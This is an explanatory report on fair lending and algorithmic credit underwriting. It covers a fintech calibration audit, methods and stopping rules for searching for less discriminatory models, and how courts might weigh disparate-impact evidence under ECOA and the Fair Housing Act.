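The December 2025 audit by Coots and colleagues tested calibration at a fintech lender in detail. The platform gave the researchers records of 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, including monthly repayments, and a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They could see every variable the underwriting model used, but not the risk score it produced. The platform had estimated race with BISG and gender from first names.

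The researchers did not rely on adverse impact ratios, because a group's low approval rate may reflect real differences in risk. Default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another have a risk near 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

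Coots and colleagues instead used a profit test proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If a lender's interest rates correctly reflect risk, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Higher profits from one group suggest that the lender has charged that group too much for its risk. The researchers measured profit as the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which the present value of the repayments equals the amount lent. A lender that lends $1,000 and receives $1,083 a year later earns 8.3%.

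| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| White | Between 8.3% and 8.8% | 10.7% |
| Hispanic | Between 8.3% and 8.8% | 12.4% |
| Asian | Between 8.3% and 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% |

Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men had therefore received favourable prices, and women had paid too much.

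#### Ruling out other explanations

The platform's target return rises with risk. Black borrowers and men had above-average default rates, and the platform set relatively high target returns for both groups. Its attitude to risk should therefore have made their loans more profitable, so it does not explain why profits on these loans were lower.

Black borrowers and men might also have been better at shopping around, accepting only unusually good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues estimated the returns the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The gaps remained, though the estimates required some guesswork about people who had never borrowed from the platform.

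The remaining explanation was an error in the risk estimates. Because the platform withheld its score, the researchers trained their own boosted-tree model on the same variables, without race or gender. Their model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it significantly underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's risk.

The platform's own model could have behaved differently, so Coots and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the platform's interest rates, which should rise with its estimate of risk. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. The platform's model therefore probably had similar errors. An outside regulator could run the same check because it requires only interest rates, defaults and estimates of each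 borrower's group.

The audit could not establish the cause. One possibility is that people with the same income and credit history differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short, a difference that the model's variables do not record.

#### Why the lender could not simply correct the model

When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, it became calibrated for every group. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks borrowers by risk, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that checked only the overall AUC could therefore miss large errors for particular groups.

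The correction would have raised approval rates by about 1.5 percentage points for women and about one point for white applicants, and lowered them by about three points for Black applicants. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would have increased by 0.8 points. If the platform had originally approved 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio, the most common measure of disparity, would have worsened from 0.80 to about 0.73, even though the model would have become more accurate for Black borrowers.

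A lender could not lawfully use the corrected model, because it would give a man and a woman with identical finances different risk scores based on their sex. That is disparate treatment under ECOA and, for housing loans, under the FHA, even if the lender intends to make the scores more accurate. The 2026 changes to Regulation B kept this ban, and the CFPB promises to seek the maximum penalties for intentional discrimination.

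Leaving the error in place could also be unlawful. If only creditworthiness can justify a disparity, as Coots and colleagues argue, women who paid too much might have a disparate-impact claim where that doctrine applies. The lender could look for new variables that explain the difference without revealing anyone's sex, but nobody knows which variables would work or whether lenders could collect them.

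#### How far the findings go

The profit test covers only the prices of loans that a lender made. A lender that refused qualified Black applicants at random but charged the rest fair prices would pass the test. The audit therefore does not show that the platform's approval decisions favoured Black applicants.

The main analysis weighted borrowers by their estimated probability of belonging to each racial group, which may also have hidden part of the gap. The researchers got similar results when they assigned each borrower to the most likely group, but that method has its own errors. People who took out three-year loans in 2019 were also still repaying them during the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' finances more than others.

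The audit covered one platform, but Coots and colleagues think the findings probably apply more widely. They cite other research in which credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The size and direction of the errors could differ at a lender with different customers or data.

### Choices the law leaves open

US credit law does not prescribe a metric for differences between groups, so two competent analysts could examine the same model and reach different conclusions, even about approvals. If a lender approves 98% of reference applicants and 92% of protected applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 0.94, which looks reassuring. But protected applicants are four times as likely to be turned down (8% versus 2%).

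The law also does not set a threshold. A lender that uses the 0.80 threshold from employment practice would accept a ratio of 0.85, while one that uses 0.90 would investigate it.

The choice of which applicants to compare can reverse the result. According to Kumar and colleagues, higher courts generally expect claimants to compare qualified applicants, not everyone who applied. In the earlier example, the lender approved 600 of 1,000 reference applicants and 450 of 1,000 protected applicants. Suppose that only 700 of the reference applicants and 500 of the protected applicants met the lender's minimum income, and that it approved nobody below the minimum. Among qualified applicants, the approval rates are 86% and 90%, so the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.05. That comparison is reasonable if the minimum income is justified. But if the claimant is challenging the minimum itself, the comparison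 leaves out the people whom the minimum excluded.

Finally, the lender has to decide how to define the groups. It could compare Black and white applicants, or look separately at Black women, who might face a disadvantage that comparisons by race or sex alone would not reveal. Finer groups mean smaller samples and more comparisons, which produce more false alarms. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. But broad groups can hide a disparity. The Los Angeles data included only 108 American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, so Fisher and colleagues combined them with multiracial applicants in a category of 2,954 people. Even a severe disparity affecting those 108 would hardly have changed the category's approval rate.

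## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a disparity in its approvals may have to look for another model that predicts default about as well but produces a smaller disparity. Such models often exist, but US law does not specify how a lender should look for them, whether it may use data on race or sex while training them, or when it may stop searching.

### Why equally accurate models approve different people

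Two credit models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that classifies ten people and gets one wrong. Ten different models could have this 10% error rate, each misjudging a different person. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

Mistakes can also fall differently on groups. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 80 of the reference applicants and 70 of the protected applicants would repay:

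| Model | Group | Would repay but refused | Would default but approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| A | Protected | 20 | 4 | 54 |
| B | Reference | 14 | 6 | 72 |
| B | Protected | 14 | 6 | 62 |

Each model makes 40 mistakes, approves 134 people and lends to 12 who default, so the lender has little reason to prefer one over the other. But the adverse impact ratio is 0.68 under model A and 0.86 under model B. Model B also approves eight fewer people in the reference group, so switching from model A to model B would deny some applicants a loan even though it costs the lender nothing.

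Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists. A current model that made few mistakes would leave little room for an alternative, but credit models make many, as the low AUC in the audit by Coots and colleagues suggests. However, a lender may not find the alternative, because developers normally compare models only on accuracy. The reduction in discrimination may also be small.

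### Removing or changing variables

The traditional method, which lenders call "drop one out", is to retrain the model without one variable and see how accuracy and the gap in approvals change. If removing a variable reduces accuracy too much, the developer can modify the variable instead. For example, the model might count income only up to a cap, or use the debt-to-income ratio instead of income.

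Lenders usually use group data only when the compliance team tests the revised model, though some also use it to decide which variables to examine. The risk of a disparate-treatment claim is low because the developer can justify each change without referring to race or sex, and because examiners have seen the method for years.

Removing a variable works better in a scorecard with seven inputs than in a boosted tree with hundreds, where the remaining variables often carry the same information. FinRegLab describes a study of Boston mortgage data by the legal scholar Talia Gillis, in which leaving out race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it only modestly reduced the gap in predicted risk between white and other borrowers. The ordinary underwriting variables also predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than the zip code did, which lenders usually exclude as a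 likely proxy for race.

### Retraining and choosing among the results

A lender can instead train many models, keep those that are accurate enough, and pick one of them with a small gap between groups. It can vary the depth of the trees, the random sample of loans used for training, the set of variables or the definition of default. A model that predicts missed payments within six months may rank applicants differently from one that predicts losses over three years. A few firms in the interviews by Black and colleagues built thousands of candidate models this way.

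Much of this search takes little extra work. Developers already use software that tries many settings and keeps the most accurate model, and Black, Koepke and colleagues consider it practically trivial to add a measure of disparity as a tie-breaker. Collecting new data costs more, but a more accurate model may recover the expense. They also cite a study of a criminal risk tool in which alternatives within 1% of the original's accuracy reduced racial disparities by more than 10%. That study varied only one stage of development, so a wider search might have found more. However, its result may not carry over to loans.

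Group data enter after training, when the lender compares the finished candidates. No candidate has learned from anyone's race or sex.

The main technical danger is choosing a model that looks fairer only because of random error in the test. Suppose a lender trains 1,000 models, each with a true approval gap of 8 percentage points, and the random error in each measurement is typically one point. If the errors are independent, the best model will appear to have a gap of about 4.8 points, although it is no fairer than the others. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on applications that were not used in the search.

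### Penalising disparity during training

Retraining at random wastes effort on models that are no fairer than the current one. Joint optimisation avoids this by making the learning algorithm reduce prediction errors and disparity together. In a simple version, it looks for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

The developer chooses λ, the weight on disparity. Suppose one model has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 10 points, and another has 20.5% and 6 points. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 21.0 and 21.1, so the algorithm selects the more accurate model. With λ at 0.2, they are 22.0 and 21.7, so it selects the fairer one. Repeating the training with different weights produces a range of candidates.

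Adversarial debiasing uses a second model, the adversary, that tries to guess each applicant's group from the predicted risk of default. Training goes back and forth:

1. The underwriting model predicts default risk.
2. The adversary guesses each applicant's group from those predictions, and the training software checks the guesses against real or estimated group data.
3. The underwriting model changes its weights to predict default better while making the adversary's guesses worse.
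4. The adversary retrains on the new predictions, and the cycle repeats.

Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents this as the company's approach to finding less discriminatory alternatives. A lender has to choose the weight on the adversary carefully, because if the adversary could learn nothing from the scores, the model could not be calibrated for groups with different default rates.

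Both methods use group data to train the model, but lenders do not need the data to decide on applications. Even so, FinRegLab found in 2023 that fear of disparate-treatment claims had slowed adoption of the methods in credit compared with other sectors, although lenders had become more comfortable letting their compliance teams use them.

### Does training with group data break the law?

Defenders of these methods emphasise that the finished model contains no field for race or sex and gives two applicants with identical files the same answer. The lender uses group data to remove an unnecessary barrier, as disparate-impact law calls for. It also cannot detect a disparity without using such data at some point.

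The opposing argument is that, while the lender is developing the model, joint optimisation may give a variable less weight because doing so helps a particular racial group. Some people FinRegLab consulted saw a substantial risk of disparate treatment even when the underwriting model receives group information only indirectly, as in adversarial debiasing.

The amended Regulation B may strengthen this argument, because its ban on proxies depends on the lender's intent. A white applicant who was refused credit could claim that a penalty on the racial gap shows that intent. The lender could answer that every variable it kept predicts default, and that it meant to avoid needless harm, not to favour anyone.

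Black, Koepke and colleagues think that lenders can largely avoid the dispute by using group data only to test finished models, which they argue should not raise disparate-treatment concerns. This is probably safer. But a lender that picks the model with the smallest racial gap out of 1,000 is still choosing it partly for its effect on racial groups, so a court taking a strict view might also object to that. The outcome would depend on whether the law covers only how a model treats applicants or also why the lender chose it. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided this for a credit model.

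### How the methods performed

FinRegLab and its Stanford partners compared the approaches on credit data, measuring accuracy by AUC and disparity by the adverse impact ratio. Removing or adjusting a few variables reduced accuracy and improved fairness little or not at all. Automated methods, including joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing, produced a range of models with clearly higher ratios and smaller losses of accuracy. The chart of results covers ratios from about 0.72 to 0.80 and AUCs from about 0.855 to 0.870, so the losses were modest.

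These results are good evidence that a lender with a complex model should not rely on dropping variables. The evidence that any particular alternative is ready for use is weaker, because FinRegLab did not test every technique or fully examine each model the tools produced. Sceptics suspect that some gains come from odd changes in the variables' weights. Such changes could be hard to defend to a bank's model reviewers, and the gains might disappear in a recession. A small overall loss of accuracy could also fall mainly on one group and lead to loans that its members cannot repay.

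### Proving that no better model exists

When a search finds no less discriminatory model, it may simply have missed one. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) avoids this problem by restricting the search to linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does. The paper's software looks for the linear model with the smallest disparity. Compared with the current model, the new one must not refuse a larger share of people who would repay or approve a larger share of people who would default.

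Setting a separate condition for each kind of mistake matters because a default costs a lender more than rejecting someone who would have repaid. A common rule of thumb is that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default, so it should approve only people with at least a 75% chance of repaying. An alternative model with the same overall accuracy could still lose the lender money if it approved more people who default.

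As the software runs, it reports the smallest disparity it has found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model on those data. When the two figures are equal, the software has proved that its model is the best possible. If the lower bound is close to the current model's disparity, the lender has evidence that no linear model would do much better.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets, with two kinds of baseline model (logistic regression and random forests, which average many decision trees). They tested these under ordinary conditions and under two kinds of change in the market or lending policy. The software found a less discriminatory model in every audit and proved that it was the best possible in 14, often within minutes. On separate test data, the alternative still had a smaller disparity than the baseline in 15 of the 18 audits.

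In one audit of FICO credit data, the baseline model refused people who would have repaid more often if they had short credit files. The gap was 13.9 percentage points, and the alternative model cut it to 3.3. On the test data, the gap fell from 10.2 points to 2.3. People with short files are not a protected group, though the researchers note that lenders use short files as a stand-in for one.

The alternatives did not always meet the two conditions on new data. In the FICO example, the alternative's error rates were both about one percentage point higher than the baseline's. The problem was much worse in a German dataset of only 1,000 people, where an alternative that had met both conditions during the audit approved 62% of defaulters in the test, compared with 34% for the baseline. A lender would not accept that model, even though its disparity was smaller.

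The method could still help a bank that buys a score and cannot see the vendor's model. The bank needs only the model's overall error rates and a set of loan records with repayment outcomes and group labels. But the software uses group data to fit the alternative, so the bank would face the same disparate-treatment question if it adopted that model. Gillis and colleagues recommend treating a discovered alternative as a reason to revisit the model's development, not as a finished replacement. A failed search does not show whether a less discriminatory model could be found using boosted trees, other variables or other applicants.

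### Choosing among trade-offs

A search usually produces several candidates, and a lender can reject some of them without making any value judgement:

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.700 | 0.80 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.698 | 0.86 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.695 | 0.84 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.690 | 0.92 |

Candidate 2 is less accurate than candidate 1 and has a larger disparity, so the lender has no reason to choose it. Choosing between candidates 1 and 3 depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to give up.

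*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework for this choice from earlier work by Lee and Floridi. The lender first defines its goals in practical terms, such as wider access to credit and less harm to minority borrowers. It then trains several kinds of model, checks them for variables that may stand in for race, plots how each performs on the competing goals, and explains its choice. Comparing different kinds of model, such as a logistic regression and a random forest, takes less effort than testing thousands of settings for one kind, so a small lender could do at least this much.

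The framework requires a lender to state its priorities but does not specify what they should be. A lender that compares only a handful of candidate models may also miss much better ones. Samad and colleagues demonstrate the approach on 2021 mortgage data collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Those data record whether lenders approved applications, not whether borrowers repaid, so a model can score as accurate by reproducing lenders' past decisions. Most of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing to restore the effects test.

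Lenders tend to use simpler rules. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some consider an alternative if it performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, some if it falls within the current model's margin of statistical error, and some if it beats an earlier version. If the current model's AUC has a confidence interval of 0.694 to 0.706, candidate 3 passes the first test but fails the second. It passes the third if the earlier version scored 0.685. Oddly, the second test would require a small lender to consider larger losses of accuracy than a big lender, because the small lender has less data and therefore a wider interval.

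According to FinRegLab, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, has proposed that a lender be required to adopt an alternative model if it reduces disparities by at least 2% for each percentage point of accuracy lost. This rule would be clear but very demanding, since a percentage point of accuracy can be worth a great deal to a large lender.

A single fixed rate for trade-offs would not settle cases where groups' interests conflict. A model that narrows the gap for Black applicants may widen it for Asian applicants, and lenders generally will not adopt an alternative that makes any protected group worse off.

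### When to stop searching

A lender could always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for deciding when it has trained enough. If c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, the lender may stop when the expected reduction from one more model is no more than

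$$\gamma = \frac{c}{b}$$

If a training run costs $2,000 and the lender values a reduction of one percentage point at $100,000, then γ is 0.02 percentage points.

The expected reduction depends on u, the smallest gap found so far:

$$g(u) = p(u)\,\mu(u)$$

Here p(u) is the probability that the next model will beat u, and μ(u) is the average improvement if it does. If one new model in 20 beats the best so far, by 0.5 points on average, the expected reduction is 0.025 points. That is worth $2,500, so the lender should train another. If only one in 100 does, the expected reduction is 0.005 points, worth $500, and the lender may stop.

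#### The high-probability bound

The lender does not know p or μ, so Hays and colleagues calculate upper limits for them. If better models were common, a long search would probably have found one already. After t models, with t at least 2, the limit on p is

$$\bar p_t = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong at any point in the search. With δ at 5%, the limit is about 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. Because it holds at every point, the lender can look at the results after each model and decide whether to go on.

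The simplest upper limit for μ is u itself, because a new model can at most close the whole gap. If the smallest gap after 60 models is 8 points, another model would be expected to reduce it by at most 11% of 8, or about 0.9 points. The lender may stop once this figure falls below γ. It can then show a court the calculation as a certificate that further retraining would probably have achieved little.

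The guarantee holds only if the lender fixes its training procedure in advance and draws each model independently. A developer who adjusts the settings after seeing each result would invalidate it. Only models that already meet the lender's business needs can count as candidates. The smallest measured gap is also probably due in part to luck, and the method assumes that the effect of luck does not shrink as the search continues.

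#### What the tests found

Hays and colleagues trained about four million logistic regression, random forest and boosted tree models on samples from three public datasets, one of them on mortgages. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points across models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another was only hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases, the gain was extremely small after fewer than ten models.

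On these figures, a lender with γ at 0.02 points might reasonably stop after roughly 60 models, costing $120,000. But the researchers could calculate the true gains only because they had designed the test to allow it. A real lender has to rely on the bound, which generally led to tens of unnecessary models in the tests, and to more with logistic regression or the mortgage data.

The bound can be far more expensive when a large gap persists. If the best gap stays at 8 points, the lender has to train about 4,560 models, at a cost of $9.1 million, before the limit falls below 0.02. The lender values closing the entire gap at only $800,000. Cheaper training does not solve this, because it also lowers γ and so requires more models. Under the formula, at 95% confidence and without further assumptions, the certificate always costs more than closing the remaining gap would be worth.

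Stronger assumptions reduce the cost. If the lender can show that no model of this kind could bring the gap below 7.5 points, a new model can improve on the 8-point gap by at most 0.5 points, and about 205 models are enough, at a cost of $410,000. But the lender has to justify the 7.5 in advance, and an opponent in court would question it. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the likely improvement from the results themselves, but this gave slightly worse bounds on their data.

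The figure of 60 models should not become a rule of thumb for lenders. Each dataset in the tests had only 3,000 records, whereas a lender may have hundreds of thousands or millions. Models trained on more data would probably differ less from one another, so retraining would help less, and each run would cost more.

### What the certificate does not settle

Before the search begins, the lender has to decide how much accuracy it can give up, because that limit determines which models are candidates. If it accepts no loss at all, it may quickly obtain a certificate for a search that had almost no chance of finding a less discriminatory model. Black, Koepke and colleagues would therefore require a firm to justify both its measure of performance and the loss it tolerates.

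The certificate also depends on b, which the lender sets even though other people benefit from a smaller disparity. A lender that values a percentage point at $10,000 instead of $100,000 raises γ from 0.02 to 0.2 and can stop much sooner. A regulator might choose $1 million, which would lower γ to 0.002. The rule does at least make the lender's choice visible. If a lender stops when another $2,000 run is expected to cut the gap by 0.1 points, it is treating a full point as worth no more than $20,000, and a court can ask whether that is reasonable.

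The certificate also does not show whether better data or different variables would narrow the gap. Suppose retraining a model on credit-bureau data never brings the gap below 8 points, but adding bank-account cash flow would bring it to 5. The lender could obtain a valid certificate for the first model without trying the second. Hays and colleagues suggest that a lender use the certificate to decide when to stop retraining and put its effort elsewhere, and that a regulator might criticise a lender that trained a million similar models when 100 would have been enough.

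### How much an alternative may cost

The law gives little guidance on how to choose b or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. HUD has taken different positions on cost. Its 2020 rule, which never took effect, required an alternative to be equally effective without imposing "materially greater costs" or other material burdens on the defendant. In 2023 it said that an alternative would not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost".

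Suppose a mortgage lender could halve a disparity by adopting a model that would add $80,000 a year in defaults. The lender would argue that this cost is material under the 2020 wording. Under the 2023 wording, the cost alone would not defeat the claim, but a larger one might. Neither version specifies how large a cost must be to defeat the claim, or whether to compare it with the lender's profits or with the benefit to borrowers. HUD's proposed repeal would not resolve these questions either.

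Other authorities are no more exact about how effective an alternative must be. Black, Koepke and colleagues found three versions of the standard in the bank regulators' 2009 examination procedures for fair lending: an alternative might have to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or merely able to serve the same purpose. In 2015 and 2016 the CFPB settled with the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota over interest markups that dealers added to loans. It identified alternative policies that would have cost the lenders revenue, which suggests that a lender may have to give up some income. In a 2021 bulletin, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large buyers of US mortgages, gave a more useful example. A lender would break the law by using a variable that causes a significant disparity but only marginally improves predictions, because it could use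 the model without that variable.

The most helpful principle for setting b comes from a 1971 employment decision, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said that the expense an employer should bear rises with the disparity. By that principle, a lender with a gap of 8 points would have to spend more than one with a gap of 2. But the decision concerned the cost of changing a practice, and the HUD statements concern the cost of adopting an alternative. Neither addresses how much a lender must spend looking for one.

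## Turning test results into evidence a court can weigh

A lender that has measured its disparities and searched for alternatives may hold hundreds of test results. A judge can use them only after working out which legal question each one is relevant to. Suppose a lender refuses a Black applicant a mortgage in March 2026, and the applicant sues under the Fair Housing Act, which still covers disparate impact. The lender's model approved 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants that year.

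### The order of proof

The judge can take the case in five steps:

| Question | Who must prove it | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the lender decide, and with which model? | Claimant | Decision log, model version, cut-off |
| Who applied? | Claimant | Application files, each applicant's group or an estimate of it |
| How large was the disparity? | Claimant | Approvals by group, calculated from those files |
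| What legitimate purpose did the model serve? | Lender | The outcome the model predicts, variable list, validation report |
| Would an alternative have served that purpose with a smaller disparity? | Claimant | Frozen copy of the training data, search log, rejected models |

The claimant has to prove four of the five, mostly with records that the lender holds.

The decision log records whether the model or a loan officer refused the applicant, which determines what the claimant can challenge. A claim over an automatic refusal concerns the model and its cut-off. If a loan officer overruled the model, the claim concerns the officer's decision, and the model's approval rates prove little.

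The lender's justification depends on what its model predicts. A validation report that compares predicted with actual defaults on later loans can support the argument that the model measures credit risk. Evidence that the model accurately reproduces loan officers' past approvals doesn't support that argument, because the model would also have copied any bias in those decisions.

The search log should list every model the lender tried, with its date, settings, accuracy and disparity. Suppose it includes a rejected model that predicted default almost as well as the one the lender chose, and would have approved 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. That model is the claimant's best evidence on the last question. But it would help the lender to have recorded at the time that the model badly underestimated losses on loans to self-employed people. A reason first given after the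 lawsuit begins is less convincing. Any stopping certificate belongs in the same file.

Scholars disagree about how much the lender must prove. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes business necessity as so diluted that it covers almost anything that furthers a firm's goals, so most predictive models would pass. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* that accuracy alone is not enough. They rely on *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), in which a transit police force required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The test disproportionately excluded women, and the force defended it by arguing that fitter officers do the job better. The appeals court rejected this "more is better" reasoning and required a cut-off that measured the minimum fitness needed for the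 job.

The analogy with lending is imperfect because a police officer may need only a certain level of fitness, but every improvement in predicting default can save a lender money.

### What a court can learn from a stored model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does, if the law requires firms to keep the algorithm's components. A rejected job applicant who suspects a human manager of bias has to infer the manager's reasons, which the manager may hide or not know.

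Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, an algorithm that scores applicants, from the trainer, an algorithm that uses past data to build the screener. People choose the outcome the trainer predicts, the variables it can use, and the training procedure, including which past cases it learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues show mathematically that any bias the screener adds must come from these three choices. Any remaining disparity reflects pre-existing differences between groups.

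Nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code, but an expert with access to the stored components can experiment with it:

1. **Change one fact.** The expert raises the refused applicant's income by $5,000, leaves everything else the same, and sees whether the model now approves the loan.
2. **Train the model again.** If the expert starts from the same data and gets a much more accurate model, the lender may have done the job carelessly or manipulated the result.
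3. **Use invented data.** The expert creates records in which Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers. If the trainer still produces a model that favours white applicants, something in the procedure is wrong.
4. **Change the outcome.** The expert compares the disparity with the one that would have resulted from predicting, for example, losses instead of missed payments.

A court may also doubt the lender's explanation if the lender's other records contradict it. For example, the lender might say it chose to predict missed payments within six months because it cares most about early default, when its records show that managers have always judged loans by total losses.

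However, a lender knows only whether the people it approved repaid. If loan officers once approved Black applicants only when they had unusually strong files, the training data contain few Black borrowers with ordinary files, and retraining the model on those data will not reveal the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and consider it neglected.

They also warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect if firms do not have to keep these records. Regulation B's 25-month retention rule for consumer applications would not be enough, because a court would also need the training data and the procedure.

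### Testing each variable

Kleinberg and colleagues explain how to investigate a model but do not set a standard for passing. Bartlett and colleagues propose one, called the input accountability test. A variable passes if it is related to a protected group only because it measures something the lender may legitimately consider.

The idea comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court rejected a prison system's minimum height and weight requirements for guards. The prison system argued that size indicated strength, but size also differs between men and women of the same strength, so the requirements excluded women who were strong enough for the job.

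In lending, Bartlett and colleagues accept only creditworthiness as a legitimate target, so a lender that predicts which customers will not shop around fails at the outset. If the target is acceptable, the analyst splits each variable into a part that the target explains and a remainder:

$$x_i = a + b\,T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here x_i is the variable's value for borrower i, T_i is the target, such as whether the borrower repaid, and ε_i is the remainder. The variable passes if the remainder is not significantly correlated with membership in the protected group. If it fails, Bartlett and colleagues would remove it from the model.

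Suppose that a lender considers whether an applicant attended a college whose former students often default on loans. It has records on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black borrowers, and 900 in each group repaid:

| Borrowers | Attended a high-default college, among those who repaid | Attended one, among those who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Black | 450 of 900 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

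The variable predicts default. Of those who attended such a college, 13.7% defaulted, compared with 7.9% of the others. But 35% of all borrowers who repaid had attended one. That share was 15 percentage points lower among White borrowers who repaid and 15 points higher among Black borrowers who repaid. The remainder depends strongly on race, so the variable fails the test. Using it would penalise many Black applicants who would have repaid.

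#### Would any variable pass?

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass. If they didn't, lenders might be unable to set individual prices at all. Bartlett and colleagues' results from applying their test to credit data suggest a much smaller effect. The model's measured fit fell only from 0.108 to 0.1054, or about 2%, which they consider workable for firms. But a small change in overall fit can accompany larger changes in who gets a loan, and another lender's variables might do worse.

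With a million records, almost any variable will have a statistically significant remainder, so a court would need a threshold for how large a correlation is acceptable. Earlier lending decisions may also have biased the repayment data. A test of single variables can also miss a proxy formed by combining several, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge.

The word "proxy" has no settled meaning either. Kumar and colleagues contrast the remainder test with a broad definition that includes any variable statistically related to a protected group. They think ECOA's history generally supports using such variables. Another definition covers only variables that predict the outcome because they are correlated with group membership.

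Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, agrees that no clear legal test exists and proposes comparing decision tools to find the one with the weakest total proxy power. This would avoid banning every imperfect variable, but a court would still have to decide which tools to compare and how much accuracy the lender could keep.

### Testing the results instead

Gillis argues against approving or banning individual variables. Machine learning identifies correlations, not causes, and other variables can replace one that the lender removes. In simulations with Boston mortgage data, a model limited to a few traditional variables also predicted default less accurately. Because the defaults were simulated, the result is an illustration, not a measure of what a real lender would lose.

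In Gillis's alternative, the lender builds its model, and a regulator runs it on a set of hypothetical borrowers and examines the resulting prices or decisions. The regulator can keep the borrowers' data secret beforehand so that the lender cannot tailor the model to them. Because the model exists before anyone borrows, the regulator can test it before it harms anyone.

The regulator can then ask whether the model treats similar borrowers alike and whether it widens or narrows disparities compared with a baseline such as traditional underwriting. Gillis recognises that keeping the same baseline permanently would set a low standard and suggests raising the standard as lending improves.

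Bartlett and colleagues object that outcome-based approaches lead firms to adjust results by race, which *Ricci* probably forbids. The objection applies more strongly to changing a model's decisions for one group than to measuring its results. A regulator can run Gillis's test without telling the lender how to respond, but a lender that fails it will feel pressure to reduce the gap somehow.

### One variable, three answers

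The college variable shows how far apart the approaches are. Suppose that the mortgage lender's earlier model ignored college. The new model uses the default rate at the applicant's college, and an expert trains a third model, equally accurate, that uses the applicant's own grades and graduation record instead:

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
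|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, without college | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| With the college's default rate | 54% | 45% | 0.83 |
| With the applicant's own college record | 54% | 49% | 0.91 |

Under the input accountability test, the lender must drop the college's default rate from its model. The model would then approve fewer people in both groups, and the ratio would fall back to 0.80. Bartlett and colleagues would accept that result if the remaining variables were unbiased, and would encourage the lender to look for a variable that measures creditworthiness more directly.

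The college variable looks beneficial under Gillis's comparison with a baseline because the disparity shrinks. This could happen if attending a low-default college helps applicants with short credit records, whom the earlier model refused.

Gillis's comparison of similar borrowers could produce a different result. Among applicants with the same income, debts and credit record, the new model might approve 60% of white and 54% of Black applicants. If the regulator compares only those who also attended similar colleges, the figures might be 60% and 59%. Gillis acknowledges that deciding who counts as similar is a value judgement that data cannot settle.

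Kleinberg and colleagues would ask why the lender collected the college's default rate but not the applicant's own results. They give the similar example of an employer that records where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there, and so overlooks strong students from poor schools. The third model would show that the lender's choice of data caused part of the disparity, which would help the claimant prove in court that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

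They also point out that a model sometimes needs data on race to correct a biased variable. In the records of 2,000 borrowers, attending a high-default college raises the default rate by 10.5 percentage points for white borrowers but only 3.6 for Black borrowers. A model without data on race will raise the predicted default rate for both groups by about six points. But a lender that scored the two groups differently would commit disparate treatment, so a US court could not treat that correction as a lawful alternative.

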